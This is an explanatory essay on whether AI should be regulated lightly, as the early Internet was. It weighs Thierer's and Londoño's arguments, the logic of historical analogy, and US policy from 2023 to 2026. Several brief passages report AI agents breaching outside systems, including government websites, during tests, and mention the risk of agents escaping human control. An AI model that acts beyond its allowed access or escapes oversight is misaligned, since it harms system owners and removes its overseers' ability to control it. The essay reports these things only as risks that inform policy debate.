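# When light regulation works: comparing AI with the Internet and telecommunications

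## The argument that AI should be governed as the Internet was

Light-touch regulation means relying on existing law, competition and industry standards, and adding new rules only after a specific harm has appeared. In debates about AI, its supporters usually cite the Internet as a precedent. Commercial use of the Internet grew rapidly in the United States in the 1990s, while the government mostly chose not to intervene, and some of the companies built on it are now among the largest in the world. The precedent has since become less appealing. Rinehart (2024), in *How Tech Regulatory Approaches Have Changed, and Not for the Better*, thinks the politics of AI is now driven by a widespread belief that government regulated the Internet too slowly. Rinehart and others who would like to repeat the approach of the 1990s regret this change.

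Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has made the general case since 2014. Juan Londoño, who analyses technology policy at the libertarian Cato Institute, has applied it to the AI models of 2026. Neither sets it out as a formal argument, but at its strongest it runs like this:

1. The Internet was a general-purpose technology, useful across most of the economy.
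2. The United States left it largely to private firms and to law that already existed.
3. That policy brought very large gains, and the harms that came with them were manageable.
4. AI resembles the Internet in the ways that made the policy work.
5. Governments should therefore give AI the same treatment.

### Two general-purpose technologies

The usual definition of a general-purpose technology comes from *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, a 1992 working paper by the economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg that the *Journal of Econometrics* published in 1995. Such a technology has three properties: many other industries use it as an input, it has room to keep improving, and each improvement makes research in those industries more productive. Electricity is the standard example. Factories, offices and homes all came to run on it, generators and motors kept getting better and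 cheaper, and cheap motors led other firms to invent things that no power company had in mind, from the washing machine to new factory layouts. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists both electricity and the Internet as historical cases.

AI fits the description well enough, but that is not enough to support the argument. The label covers how a technology spreads and raises productivity, but not how much damage it can do. Nor is it a reason to leave things to the market. The two economists found that when the makers and users of such a technology deal only through arm's-length sales, innovation on both sides comes "too little, too late". They were worried about coordination, not safety, but their work still gives no reason to presume that premise 5 is true.

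Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time. In late 2026, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build them. One model can hold a conversation, analyse documents and write software. It can also work as an agent, which means that someone gives it a goal and it operates a computer through many steps with little supervision. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on how governments should prepare for more powerful AI, says that engineers at some of the leading companies report that current models write a large majority of the code for the next ones.

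Hacking is the AI ability that has most alarmed officials. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but withheld it from general release. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch* (2026), the company said Mythos could disable software that power plants, banks and armed forces rely on. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports disclosures by AI companies that their agents had breached outside systems, including government websites, during tests.

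### Why advocates would rather wait

In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2016) advocates the policy named in the title. Under this policy, people may by default try new technologies and business models without asking first, and anyone who wants to stop them has to show that serious harm will follow. He contrasts it with the precautionary principle, under which developers have to prove the absence of harm before going ahead.

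Thierer's main reason is that nobody can list the good uses of a new technology in advance. A rule written early will therefore block some of them, and nobody will notice the loss because the blocked uses never come into being. Economists call such forgone benefits opportunity costs. His example is ARPAnet, the government network that preceded the Internet. A 1982 handbook at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned students that using it for anything outside government business was illegal, and that sending e-mail for profit could get the university into serious trouble. The government opened the network to commerce in the early 1990s, and online shops, search engines and social networks followed. Thierer thinks the people behind the ban meant well but could not imagine what they were preventing. The case shows how large unseen losses can be, though it is a slightly loose precedent,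 since the ban set the terms for using a government network and did not regulate a private industry.

Londoño makes the same point about AI in *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (Washington Examiner, May 2026). Some Trump administration officials, alarmed by AI's new hacking abilities, wanted to regulate AI the way drugs are regulated, only a couple of months after the White House had proposed a light-touch national framework. Londoño opposed them, arguing that no lawmaker or regulator thirty years ago expected the Internet to produce thriving online commerce or many small online businesses, and that strict safety rules would have been disastrous.

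Officials did foresee online commerce. Thierer's own history of the period, the R Street Institute's *The Policy Origins of the Digital Revolution* (2024), reports that President Clinton predicted in 1997 that the Internet would generate hundreds of billions of dollars in goods and services within a few years. His adviser Ira Magaziner put the figure at $300 billion by 2002. But officials could not foresee the forms online commerce would take, and that is enough for the argument, because a regulator in 1997 could have made room for online shops and still have outlawed something nobody had yet thought of.

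Early rules also become outdated quickly. Magaziner held that any policy tied to a given technology would be out of date before it took effect, and Winter and Bullock give an example. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost immediately. They think the hands-off policy towards the Internet holds up well by comparison. Their judgement carries some weight because they reject Thierer's conclusion about AI.

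Thierer cites official estimates that the American digital economy added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, about a tenth of national output. He counts 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies as American and blames Europe's weaker performance on its heavier rules. He traces American success to choices made in the 1990s, above all the Clinton administration's 1997 Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, which asked governments to let the private sector lead.

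### Rules before release and remedies after harm

Thierer and his opponents disagree largely about when the law should act. An advance rule requires a firm to do something, such as obtain a licence or pass a safety test, before it builds or sells a product. The most common example in the AI debate is prescription drugs, which a manufacturer cannot sell until it has satisfied the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Thierer dislikes the spread of that model. He complains, for instance, that in 2013 the FDA ordered the company 23andMe to stop marketing health information with its $99 home genetic test.

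An after-the-fact remedy is a lawsuit, fine or recall that follows a harm. A firm can sell its product without prior approval, but if the product injures someone, the victim sues or a regulator brings a case. The firm pays, and other firms take more care because they expect the same treatment. Thierer told a House subcommittee in May 2025 that American law already has many such remedies for AI: the law on unfair and deceptive practices, civil rights law, product liability, recall powers, and the common law that judges have developed case by case. He cited the attorney general of Massachusetts, who advised in 2024 that the state's consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws apply to AI as they would to anything else.

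Both approaches have drawbacks when no one yet knows which products are dangerous. An advance rule can prevent the first accident, but it delays every product, including the harmless ones, and the people harmed by a regulator's excessive caution are hard to identify. After-the-fact remedies let harmless products reach the market at once, but some people are hurt before anyone learns which products are dangerous. The threat of a lawsuit also deters a firm only if people notice the harm, can trace it to that firm and can collect damages. Thierer accepts these risks because he thinks most technological harms are small or reversible and that people adapt to new technologies faster than critics expect.

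In testimony to another House subcommittee that September, Thierer (2025) also proposed dividing the work of government along this line. States would continue to punish harmful uses of AI after the fact, under laws that apply to everyone. On algorithmic discrimination, he wanted Congress to bar states from requiring audits or impact assessments of AI systems in advance.

### What "let the market sort it out" can mean

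The phrase covers several policies, and critics sometimes attack the one with the fewest defenders, which is to have no law at all. John Perry Barlow, a founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote the manifesto for that idea in 1996. His "Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace" said governments had no sovereignty online. Rinehart, who quotes it, cannot imagine an advocacy group issuing anything similar now, and neither Thierer nor Londoño asks for an absence of law.

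A more common position is that existing law is enough. In his 2024 essay, Thierer opposed any new AI agency or licensing scheme and wanted existing policies and the courts to deal with problems as they arise. The R Street Institute's *We absolutely do not need an FDA for AI* repeats his argument that America had no "Federal Internet Agency" for the digital revolution and needs no "Department of AI" now. Rinehart calls the older American approach "minimally viable regulation", after the bare first product a start-up releases. Under this approach, lawmakers begin with the fewest rules that will solve a specific problem and adjust them as they see the results.

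Others would add voluntary standards to existing law. Winter and Bullock describe Thierer's view this way, and Londoño recommended the same approach in May 2026. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, publishes voluntary guidelines for managing AI risks. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Most frontier AI companies have agreed to let CAISI test their models before launch. Londoño sees it as an early warning system that gives outsiders some check on companies' safety claims without requiring a licence. In June President Trump signed an executive order that, according to Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, set up a voluntary 30-day testing programme before release and disclaimed any authority for mandatory licensing.

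The voluntary arrangement proved fragile within weeks. When Anthropic widened access to Mythos and a related model, Fable, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both, even those living in the United States. Anthropic could not enforce the ban, so it shut the models down. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, called the result "a licensing system in disguise" and in some ways worse than an open one like the FDA's, because the FDA must at least decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks. He asked Congress to pass a statute with clear criteria that apply only to significant risks, and checks on the regulators.

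So the leading advocates of a light touch do want some new law. Thierer, in his September 2025 testimony, would have NIST and its testing centre oversee the safety of frontier models, with more authority and money from Congress. Both men also want preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. Londoño (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI Framework*, also draws the case for preemption from earlier digital technologies, where he thinks a patchwork of rules proved costly and confusing. These advocates therefore agree with critics who say AI needs some law. They disagree over how much, if anything, government should require of AI developers before harm occurs.

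### Where the argument can fail

The history in premise 2 may be wrong. Thierer himself credits much of the boom to Section 230, a provision of the Telecommunications Act of 1996 that shields online services from liability for what their users post. He also praises the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998. Congress wrote both for the Internet. Section 230 also took away a legal remedy for harm that had already happened, which fits poorly with his assurance that lawsuits under existing law will address AI's harms.

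Premise 3 is a causal claim, and the success may have had other causes. American firms also had a large home market, plentiful venture capital and a network built with public research money. *Law Proofing the Future (2026)*, a legal essay wary of early legislation, cites the law professor Anu Bradford, who calls the supposed trade-off between regulation and innovation a "false choice".

There is also disagreement about whether the harms were manageable. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that Congress never dealt with the problems of search engines, app stores, cloud computing and data brokers, and that market concentration and corporate secrecy grew as a result. AI companies now get their data and customers through those same markets, so on this account the old harms carry over to AI. Londoño responds to similar complaints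 about social media by arguing that heavier rules would have done more harm than good. That may be true, but showing it would require estimating how the Internet would have developed under those rules.

AI may differ from the Internet in ways that matter for regulation. Winter and Bullock grant that governments probably overregulated nuclear power stations, at great cost, but point out that nobody wants a free market in nuclear weapons. They think confidence in a hands-off policy usually rests on an unstated doubt that AI will become very powerful.

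Thierer's own book leaves room for the objection. He allows precaution where a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, and cites restrictions on owning uranium and bazookas as examples. He generally rules it out for harms that are improbable or distant. A catastrophe that is unlikely or some years off fits part of each description, and for such cases he offers only a general instruction to weigh costs against benefits. Many of the harms people fear from frontier AI are of this kind.

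## How comparisons with earlier technologies work as evidence

Using the Internet's history to predict how light regulation of AI would turn out is an argument from analogy. Such an argument lists features that a known case and a new case share, and concludes that the new case will also share some further feature of the known one. Here, the further feature is that light regulation turned out well. The conclusion never follows with certainty, and even a long list of shared features may give it no support. The strength of the argument depends mostly on whether those features caused the outcome in the known case.

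### When a likeness supports a conclusion

*Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses two arguments that show why a comparison needs more than a list of similarities. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets resemble Earth in orbiting the Sun, turning on an axis and, in several cases, having moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" that they might also have living creatures. In 1610 Galileo saw points of light on the Moon through his telescope, just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. He concluded that the Moon has mountains, because on Earth sunlight reaches the peaks before the valleys. Galileo's argument was much better than Reid's, even though it relied on fewer similarities. He knew what causes the pattern on Earth and had good reason to think that light behaves the same way on the Moon, whereas Reid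 did not show that any of his similarities had produced life on Earth.

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse turned this into a test. She set out an analogy as a table with one column for each case. The rows show likenesses between the cases, and the columns show connections within each case, such as the link between high ground and early light. Hesse accepted an analogy only if the connections in the known case were causal and nobody had shown that something essential to them was missing from the new case. The Internet's column would start with features such as "general-purpose", "digital" and "built by private firms" and end with large gains and manageable harm. AI shares those features, but if the Internet's harms stayed manageable because an early website could do little physical damage, the shared features would be no reason to expect the same of AI.

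Hesse's causal rule may be too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory. Pointed metal attracts electricity, so he predicted that it would also attract lightning. He was right, although he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the thirteenth. But Franklin also called for an experiment to test his prediction, and nobody can rerun the 1990s with heavier regulation of the Internet, so a policy comparison is harder to justify without a causal link.

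In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed a different theory, in which a good analogy matches the relations between things rather than the things themselves. Electric current is like water in a pipe because voltage drives current roughly as pressure drives water, though wires and pipes look nothing alike. This theory rules out many shallow comparisons, but a close match can still mislead. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which might suggest that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars is frozen today but was warmer 3.5 billion years ago. Because cold makes life harder, ancient Mars is the better candidate, even though it resembles Antarctica less. The fast adoption of both the Internet and AI may be a similarity of this kind. Fast adoption helps explain large gains, but it also means that a fault reaches more people before anyone corrects it.

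### Listing likenesses and differences

The historian Ernest May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt turned their Harvard course on using history in government into a book, *Thinking in Time* (1986). Harvard Business Review's *Harvard Business Essentials, Decision Making* (2005) condenses their method into five questions: what we know about the situation, what is unclear, what we are presuming, how the situation is like past events, and how it differs. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, May and Neustadt hoped that staff would routinely list these points, because leaders under time pressure tend to accept the first analogy that comes to mind as the answer.

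The question about presumptions matters even when nobody has mentioned a precedent. A review of the book in The New York Review of Books gives an example from Jimmy Carter's presidency, when officials learned of a Soviet brigade in Cuba and assumed that Moscow was starting something new. The row helped sink a nuclear arms treaty in the Senate. The reviewer thinks officials could have avoided this by asking when the brigade had arrived.

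For AI, the known facts would include AI companies' reports that their agents broke into outside systems during tests. It is unclear how much damage such agents could do if hostile people used them. Thierer's view that most technological harms are small or reversible is a presumption, at least until someone shows that it holds for AI.

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, listed likenesses and differences for four technologies at once. He wrote the study for RAND, a policy research organisation, and chose technologies whose regulation influential people already wanted to copy for AI. He compared them on four features:

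| | Dangerous to safety or security | Has both civilian and military uses | Hard for newcomers to develop | Relies on equipment or materials that governments can control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The answers for genetic engineering describe the period around 1975, when scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on limits for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The table has no row for AI. Vermeer thinks the answers differ between kinds of AI and will depend on how the technology develops.

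He found two similarities between AI and the Internet. Both are information technologies whose end products are not physical. Both were also developed mainly for nonmilitary uses, and public bodies did not lead the governance of either when he wrote, although the Defense Department had funded the Internet's early development. The key difference is that the Internet posed no overt risk to human safety or national security when it began, whereas people have associated AI with such risks from the start.

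Vermeer therefore concludes that the Internet model might suit AI if AI poses minimal risks, above all to human safety. Governments would then fund promising work that lacks commercial backing, step in on matters such as privacy and biased decisions, and leave the rest to private bodies that set standards by consensus, as the Internet's engineers do. If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor, he prefers nuclear technology as a model. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, he prefers genetic engineering.

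The argument depends almost entirely on whether the condition holds. Supporters and critics of the Internet model disagree largely about how dangerous AI is, and the Internet's safety record is not evidence of that. Vermeer asks the model's supporters to explain how it would deal with the serious risks that worry other people, and with international rivals who do not share the Internet's norms of openness.

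### Different cases, different lessons

The political scientist Alexander George calls it dangerous to draw lessons from a single case, and notes that Neustadt and May warned policy specialists against relying on one analogy. People can also draw opposite lessons from the same technology. Vermeer thinks the early Internet may be the best case on record of governance led by the private sector. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) treats the same history as a missed opportunity.

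Bommasani and colleagues conclude from the Internet's security problems that policymakers should build safety into a technology early, while it is still easy to change. Engineers designed the Internet's first protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that was supposed to count the machines on the network. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses remained as the Internet became commercial.

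Both accounts can be true, because Vermeer mostly describes who made the decisions and the California authors describe one result. But the Morris episode makes Vermeer's "No" on the Internet's dangers look generous. That answer fairly describes what people feared when the Internet began, but it is less fair to apply it to the network the public started using in the 1990s.

The other cases in the California report give less support to light regulation. By the 1950s researchers had strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. The tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, but in public they stressed doubt. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on each pack. Oil companies did something similar with climate change. ExxonMobil's scientists modelled future warming fairly accurately while the company called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues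 conclude from these cases that AI companies should disclose what they know about risks and that independent experts should check it.

Londoño's case for preemption rests on earlier digital technologies, but tobacco is also relevant, because weak federal tobacco rules overrode states that wanted to do more. A legislator who knew only one of these histories could form strong views about preemption and become less sure of them after learning the other.

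The same report uses seat belts to argue that safety rules need not hold back an industry. The federal government required them in new cars in 1968, over car makers' opposition, and they have since saved about 8,900 lives a year without making American cars uncompetitive. The report does not suggest that AI companies have the motives of tobacco companies, and it acknowledges that a seat belt protects the person who wears it, whereas nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society as a whole.

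Nuclear technology also offers more than one case. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on different parts of its history. Some look at the Manhattan Project, whose secrets leaked to Soviet spies despite tight security. The philosopher Toby Ord infers from this that AI companies should not put off safety work until just before they build very powerful systems, since rivals would be close behind and leave them little time. Others study the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, which suggests that an AI treaty will fail if it locks in one country's lead. Still others draw on the regulation of nuclear power stations and propose requiring AI developers to show that certain risks are below a set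 limit.

Critics of the nuclear analogy object that a bomb is a narrow military technology, while AI is software with uses across the economy and is developed mostly by private firms. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the comparison can be useful without close similarity. It gives analysts a vocabulary for dangerous rivalries, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because governments once took similar ones seriously. It can also show that a policy will not transfer. For example, inspectors can track uranium far more easily than software, so there is reason to doubt that nuclear-style inspections would work on AI models. These uses are good reasons to study nuclear history but weaker reasons to copy nuclear policy, since none of them shows that a given policy would succeed with AI.

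### How such arguments go wrong

In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collects 55 comparisons for AI and sorts them into five groups. The groups cover what AI is (a brain, a black box), how it works (an evolutionary process, a pattern-matcher), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal), what it is for (a weapon, the new electricity) and what side effects it has (a pollutant, a source of catastrophic risk).

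Because so many comparisons are available, it is easy to decide on a conclusion first and then find a comparison that supports it. Maas describes lawsuits in which artists accused the makers of AI image generators of copyright infringement. The artists called the models "collage tools" that store compressed copies of their pictures. Some people on the other side compared the models to an art inspector who measures every picture in detail, which made them sound much more lawful. It would be more useful to find out whether the models store copies, which neither comparison establishes.

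Another mistake is to look only at technologies that turned out well. Thierer and Londoño base much of their case for light regulation on the success of the Internet. To judge whether the policy caused that success, one would also need to look at lightly regulated products that did great harm, such as cigarettes before 1966. Supporters of stricter regulation can make the same mistake. Bommasani and colleagues present seat belts, building codes and pesticide rules explicitly as examples of good outcomes. Their list does not include American export controls on encryption, which Vermeer counts as a failed policy.

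Surface likeness causes trouble because it affects which cases come to mind. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) describes an experiment that tested this with popular films such as *Jurassic Park*. The researchers gave participants a new situation and asked for a persuasive analogy. Every situation had the same underlying structure as a film they had seen, but only some resembled it on the surface. 70 percent of participants used the film when the surface matched, compared with 30 percent when it did not. Experts do better in their own field, but the result suggests that someone who needs a precedent for a new digital technology will tend to think of an older digital technology, whether or not it is the most instructive one.

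In AI law, for example, a court might treat chatbots like search engines because a user types a question into either and gets an answer. Search engines have some protection from liability under Section 230. Maas points out that this protection would not apply to a chatbot if a court regarded its answers as content that its maker helped to create. The legal result should depend on who produced the words, even if the two services look similar.

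### How a comparison sets the agenda

Comparisons also influence policy before anyone weighs them as evidence. According to Maas, they affect whether an issue gets attention, which groups campaign together, and which solutions seem natural. For over a decade the American military called the Internet "cyberspace" and treated it as a domain of war alongside land, sea, air and space. Maas thinks this helped expand the military's role in cybersecurity and create a new command for it.

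For AI, he gives the example of calling a model a "product", which suggests that ordinary product safety law is enough. *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, The Regulatory Review's summary of his work, explains that the word also draws attention away from dangers that arise while a company is still developing a model, and from damage to fundamental rights that does not look like consumer harm. Similarly, a committee that thinks of AI as the new electricity will probably discuss jobs and economic growth, while one that thinks of nuclear weapons will discuss foreign rivals and how to stop the technology spreading.

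The effect has limits. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which participants read about crime described as either a "beast" or a "virus". Most people in both groups favoured tougher law enforcement, though the majority was larger among those who read about a beast. A metaphor may therefore change a close decision without overturning settled opinions.

### Whether comparisons should count at all

A sceptic could conclude that comparisons with earlier technologies deserve no weight, and that policymakers should study AI directly rather than look to the 1990s. Philosophers have never found an acceptable general rule for telling good analogies from bad ones. One of them, John Norton, argues that no such rule exists and that the strength of each analogy depends on particular facts about the two cases. Hatz notes that scholars of the nuclear analogy have only one case to work from and cannot observe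 what other policies would have done. Both problems apply equally to the Internet.

The usual reply is that nobody can avoid reasoning from history. May, Neustadt and Zelikow (1996) observe in their Harvard course syllabus, *Reasoning from History*, that much of what passes for common sense is inference from experience. According to the Harvard Kennedy School, Neustadt and May regarded historical thinking as a reflex and wanted officials to notice it so that they could control it. A sceptic who rejects all analogies might propose waiting until AI has done some harm before regulating it. Waiting is sensible only if the first harms will be visible and fairly small, as they have been with many ordinary products. The sceptic is then comparing AI with those products, and because the comparison is unstated, nobody will think to list the differences.

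This reply is right that comparisons are hard to avoid, but that does not make them reliable. They can still provide weak support for an idea. When Charles Darwin compared natural selection to the breeding of farm animals, he thought the likeness made his theory probable only to "some very slight degree", which was enough to make it worth testing. The Internet comparison gives at least that much support to light regulation of AI. To make a stronger case, its supporters would have to find out what kept the Internet's harms manageable and show that AI has it too.

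## How lawmakers and companies use the comparisons

American politicians and AI companies have compared AI with the Internet more confidently than the evidence justifies. They have also compared it with nuclear technology, prescription drugs and aircraft. Between 2023 and 2026 each comparison came with a specific proposal, and most of the proposals failed.

### From social media to nuclear inspectors

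In 2023 senators mostly cited the Internet as a warning. At a hearing that May, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, said Congress had failed to act in time on social media and must not repeat the mistake with AI. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, asked whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atomic bomb. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified in favor of a federal agency that would license the most capable models.

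Within days of the hearing, Altman and two colleagues also proposed an international AI body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The new body would inspect and audit any project above a set level of capability or computing power, and could restrict how developers released the results. Three years later, no such body exists.

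The domestic effort also stalled. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, wanted a bipartisan law and organised off-the-record meetings on AI for senators. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) calls the secrecy a consequential mistake. Congress did not create a licensing agency or apply Blumenthal's lesson to social media itself, which still lacked the rules lawmakers had long promised, according to WCBM's *White House continues its push to advance AI action plan*.

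### The Internet as a model for federal policy

By 2025 Republicans controlled Congress and the White House, and the Internet had become an example to follow. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, promised an AI bill modelled on how Congress and President Clinton treated the early Internet. He introduced the SANDBOX Act that September. According to Mondaq, the White House science office would set up a "regulatory sandbox", in which companies test products while the government relaxes some of its rules. In May 2025 Altman, who had asked for licences two years earlier, told Cruz's committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

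The boldest use of the Internet model was a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the House passed in May 2025 as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. Thierer had proposed such a "learning period" a year earlier and cited as a precedent the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which stopped states from taxing Internet access. The precedent is only partly apt, because the AI ban would have taken away a way for states to protect their residents rather than a source of revenue, and Congress had no federal AI law ready to replace state rules.

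In the Senate, Cruz tied the ban to federal broadband money, so a state that took the money would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a shorter, five-year version with him and then withdrew her support. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz voted for removal once the deal had collapsed. *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (Kim and O'Brien, 2026) calls Blackburn instrumental in the defeat. She had said that Congress should not block state laws before passing its own protections for children online and for privacy. Like Thierer, she was reasoning from the Internet's history, but she was thinking of the harms that Congress had left alone, while he was thinking of the growth of online business.

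States continued to pass AI laws. In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed that December, imposes similar duties. Neither law requires companies to get approval before releasing a model. California's legislators drew on the report by Bommasani and colleagues, which Governor Gavin Newsom had commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024. The report used the histories of tobacco and oil to argue for disclosure requirements like those in SB 53.

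Trump then tried to stop such laws without Congress. In an executive order on December 11, 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws and withhold some broadband money from those states. Because a president cannot override state law by himself, he also asked his advisers to draft legislation.

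The White House published the resulting framework on March 20, 2026. Under it, Congress would override state AI laws that it considers too burdensome. Kim and O'Brien quote the main limits on states, which "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" and should not penalise a developer when someone else uses its product to break the law. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, and their say over where companies build data centres. The White House also advised Congress to rely on existing agencies and industry standards rather than create a new federal body to regulate AI.

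Rama Elluru of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a research group, describes the American habit as "wait and see" in GovCIO Media & Research's *White House AI Framework Revives Early Internet Governance Debates*. She compares the framework's protections with Section 230. The closest match is the provision that would protect AI developers from state penalties when other people misuse their systems, much as Section 230 protects websites. But the White House left out the most serious dangers, such as AI agents that escape human control. The Internet model didn't cover that problem because posts on a website had never caused it.

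### Mythos and the drug comparison

A few weeks later Anthropic announced Mythos. The company said the model could find and exploit "zero-day" flaws, which a program's makers do not yet know about, in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access only to selected partners, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first. According to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with leading financial executives. Federal agencies rushed to get access. OpenAI soon offered a similar model to a small group of its own.

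The alarm led to a different comparison in the White House, where Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the FDA approves medicines. The German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026) attributes the change of tone to Mythos and the coming midterm elections, since nearly twice as many voters had a negative view of AI as a positive one. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and more than 60 other figures on the populist right also urged the president to require testing of advanced models.

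The proposal met immediate resistance. David Sacks, who had stepped down as the White House's AI adviser in March but still had influence with the president, argued that Chinese models would have comparable hacking abilities within six months. He wanted to strengthen American computer systems and leave American companies alone. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, played down Hassett's remarks inside the administration.

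The draft order kept little of the drug model. Developers could choose to give the government access to their most capable models for 90 days before release, and one clause barred reading the order as authorising mandatory licences. Görgen also objects to the choice of regulator. Congress created the FDA, the public can comment on its rules and find out why it approved a drug, and companies can challenge its decisions in court. The draft gave the testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that would keep its results classified, so nobody outside government would learn why it was worried about a model.

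Trump planned to sign this draft on May 21, but the White House cancelled the signing when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. Görgen, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk had all spoken to the president since the previous evening. Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the United States' lead over China. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks relayed industry fears that a voluntary review would become a licensing system, and that another source said Trump "just hates regulation".

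Frazier and Rozenshtein take the industry's worries seriously. A company that waits 90 days releases its model later than one that does not, and the government might lack the staff to test every model, since companies had released six in one recent three-month period. Frazier and Rozenshtein still supported the draft because they thought that without a settled procedure, officials would make demands case by case and would probably overreact after the first big attack. The export controls that the White House imposed on Mythos and Fable a few weeks later fit that prediction, although no attack prompted them.

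### What the June order changed

Trump signed an order on June 2 after all. Its text hardly differs from the cancelled version, though Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* describes that version as stricter. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the signed text nearly identical to the leaked draft. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, finds two notable changes. The government's period of access fell from 90 days to 30, and the agencies must now also consult the Secretary of Commerce. Axios credits Sacks with getting the shorter period and keeping the scheme voluntary when others wanted it compulsory.

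Many accounts also misdescribe the 30 days. Fortune (2026) reported that the government could vet models for up to a month before their public release. The order's full text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), places the 30 days before a developer gives the model to "other trusted partners". Just Security points out that those partners might then have exclusive access to the model for an indefinite time. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough for the order to cover. Trump also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The only compulsion therefore falls on users who have already broken the law, which is how supporters of light regulation think the law should work.

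Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Scientific American's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026) described a fundamental break with the hands-off approach. CSIS thought Mythos had done very little to alter that approach. The details support CSIS, because the main developers had already agreed to CAISI's tests and the order mostly extended that practice to more agencies. The German Marshall Fund put CAISI's full-time staff at only 20 to 30.

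### The companies' own comparisons

OpenAI and Anthropic both asked for more than Trump had ordered. The same week as the order, OpenAI published a blueprint that proposed what it calls "reverse federalism". States would work out rules first. Congress would then turn the common parts of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois bill into federal law that overrides the states. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, and developers would pay for independent audits each year.

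*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, examined the plan clause by clause. Under the plan, CAISI could not stop a release, and if it missed its deadline the company could go ahead anyway. The evaluation would therefore restrain companies only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. Khan's other main worry is that if Congress overrode state laws first, California's working law would disappear years before the federal system could replace it. Congress could override state laws in a day, but there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or the extent to which AI systems are improving themselves.

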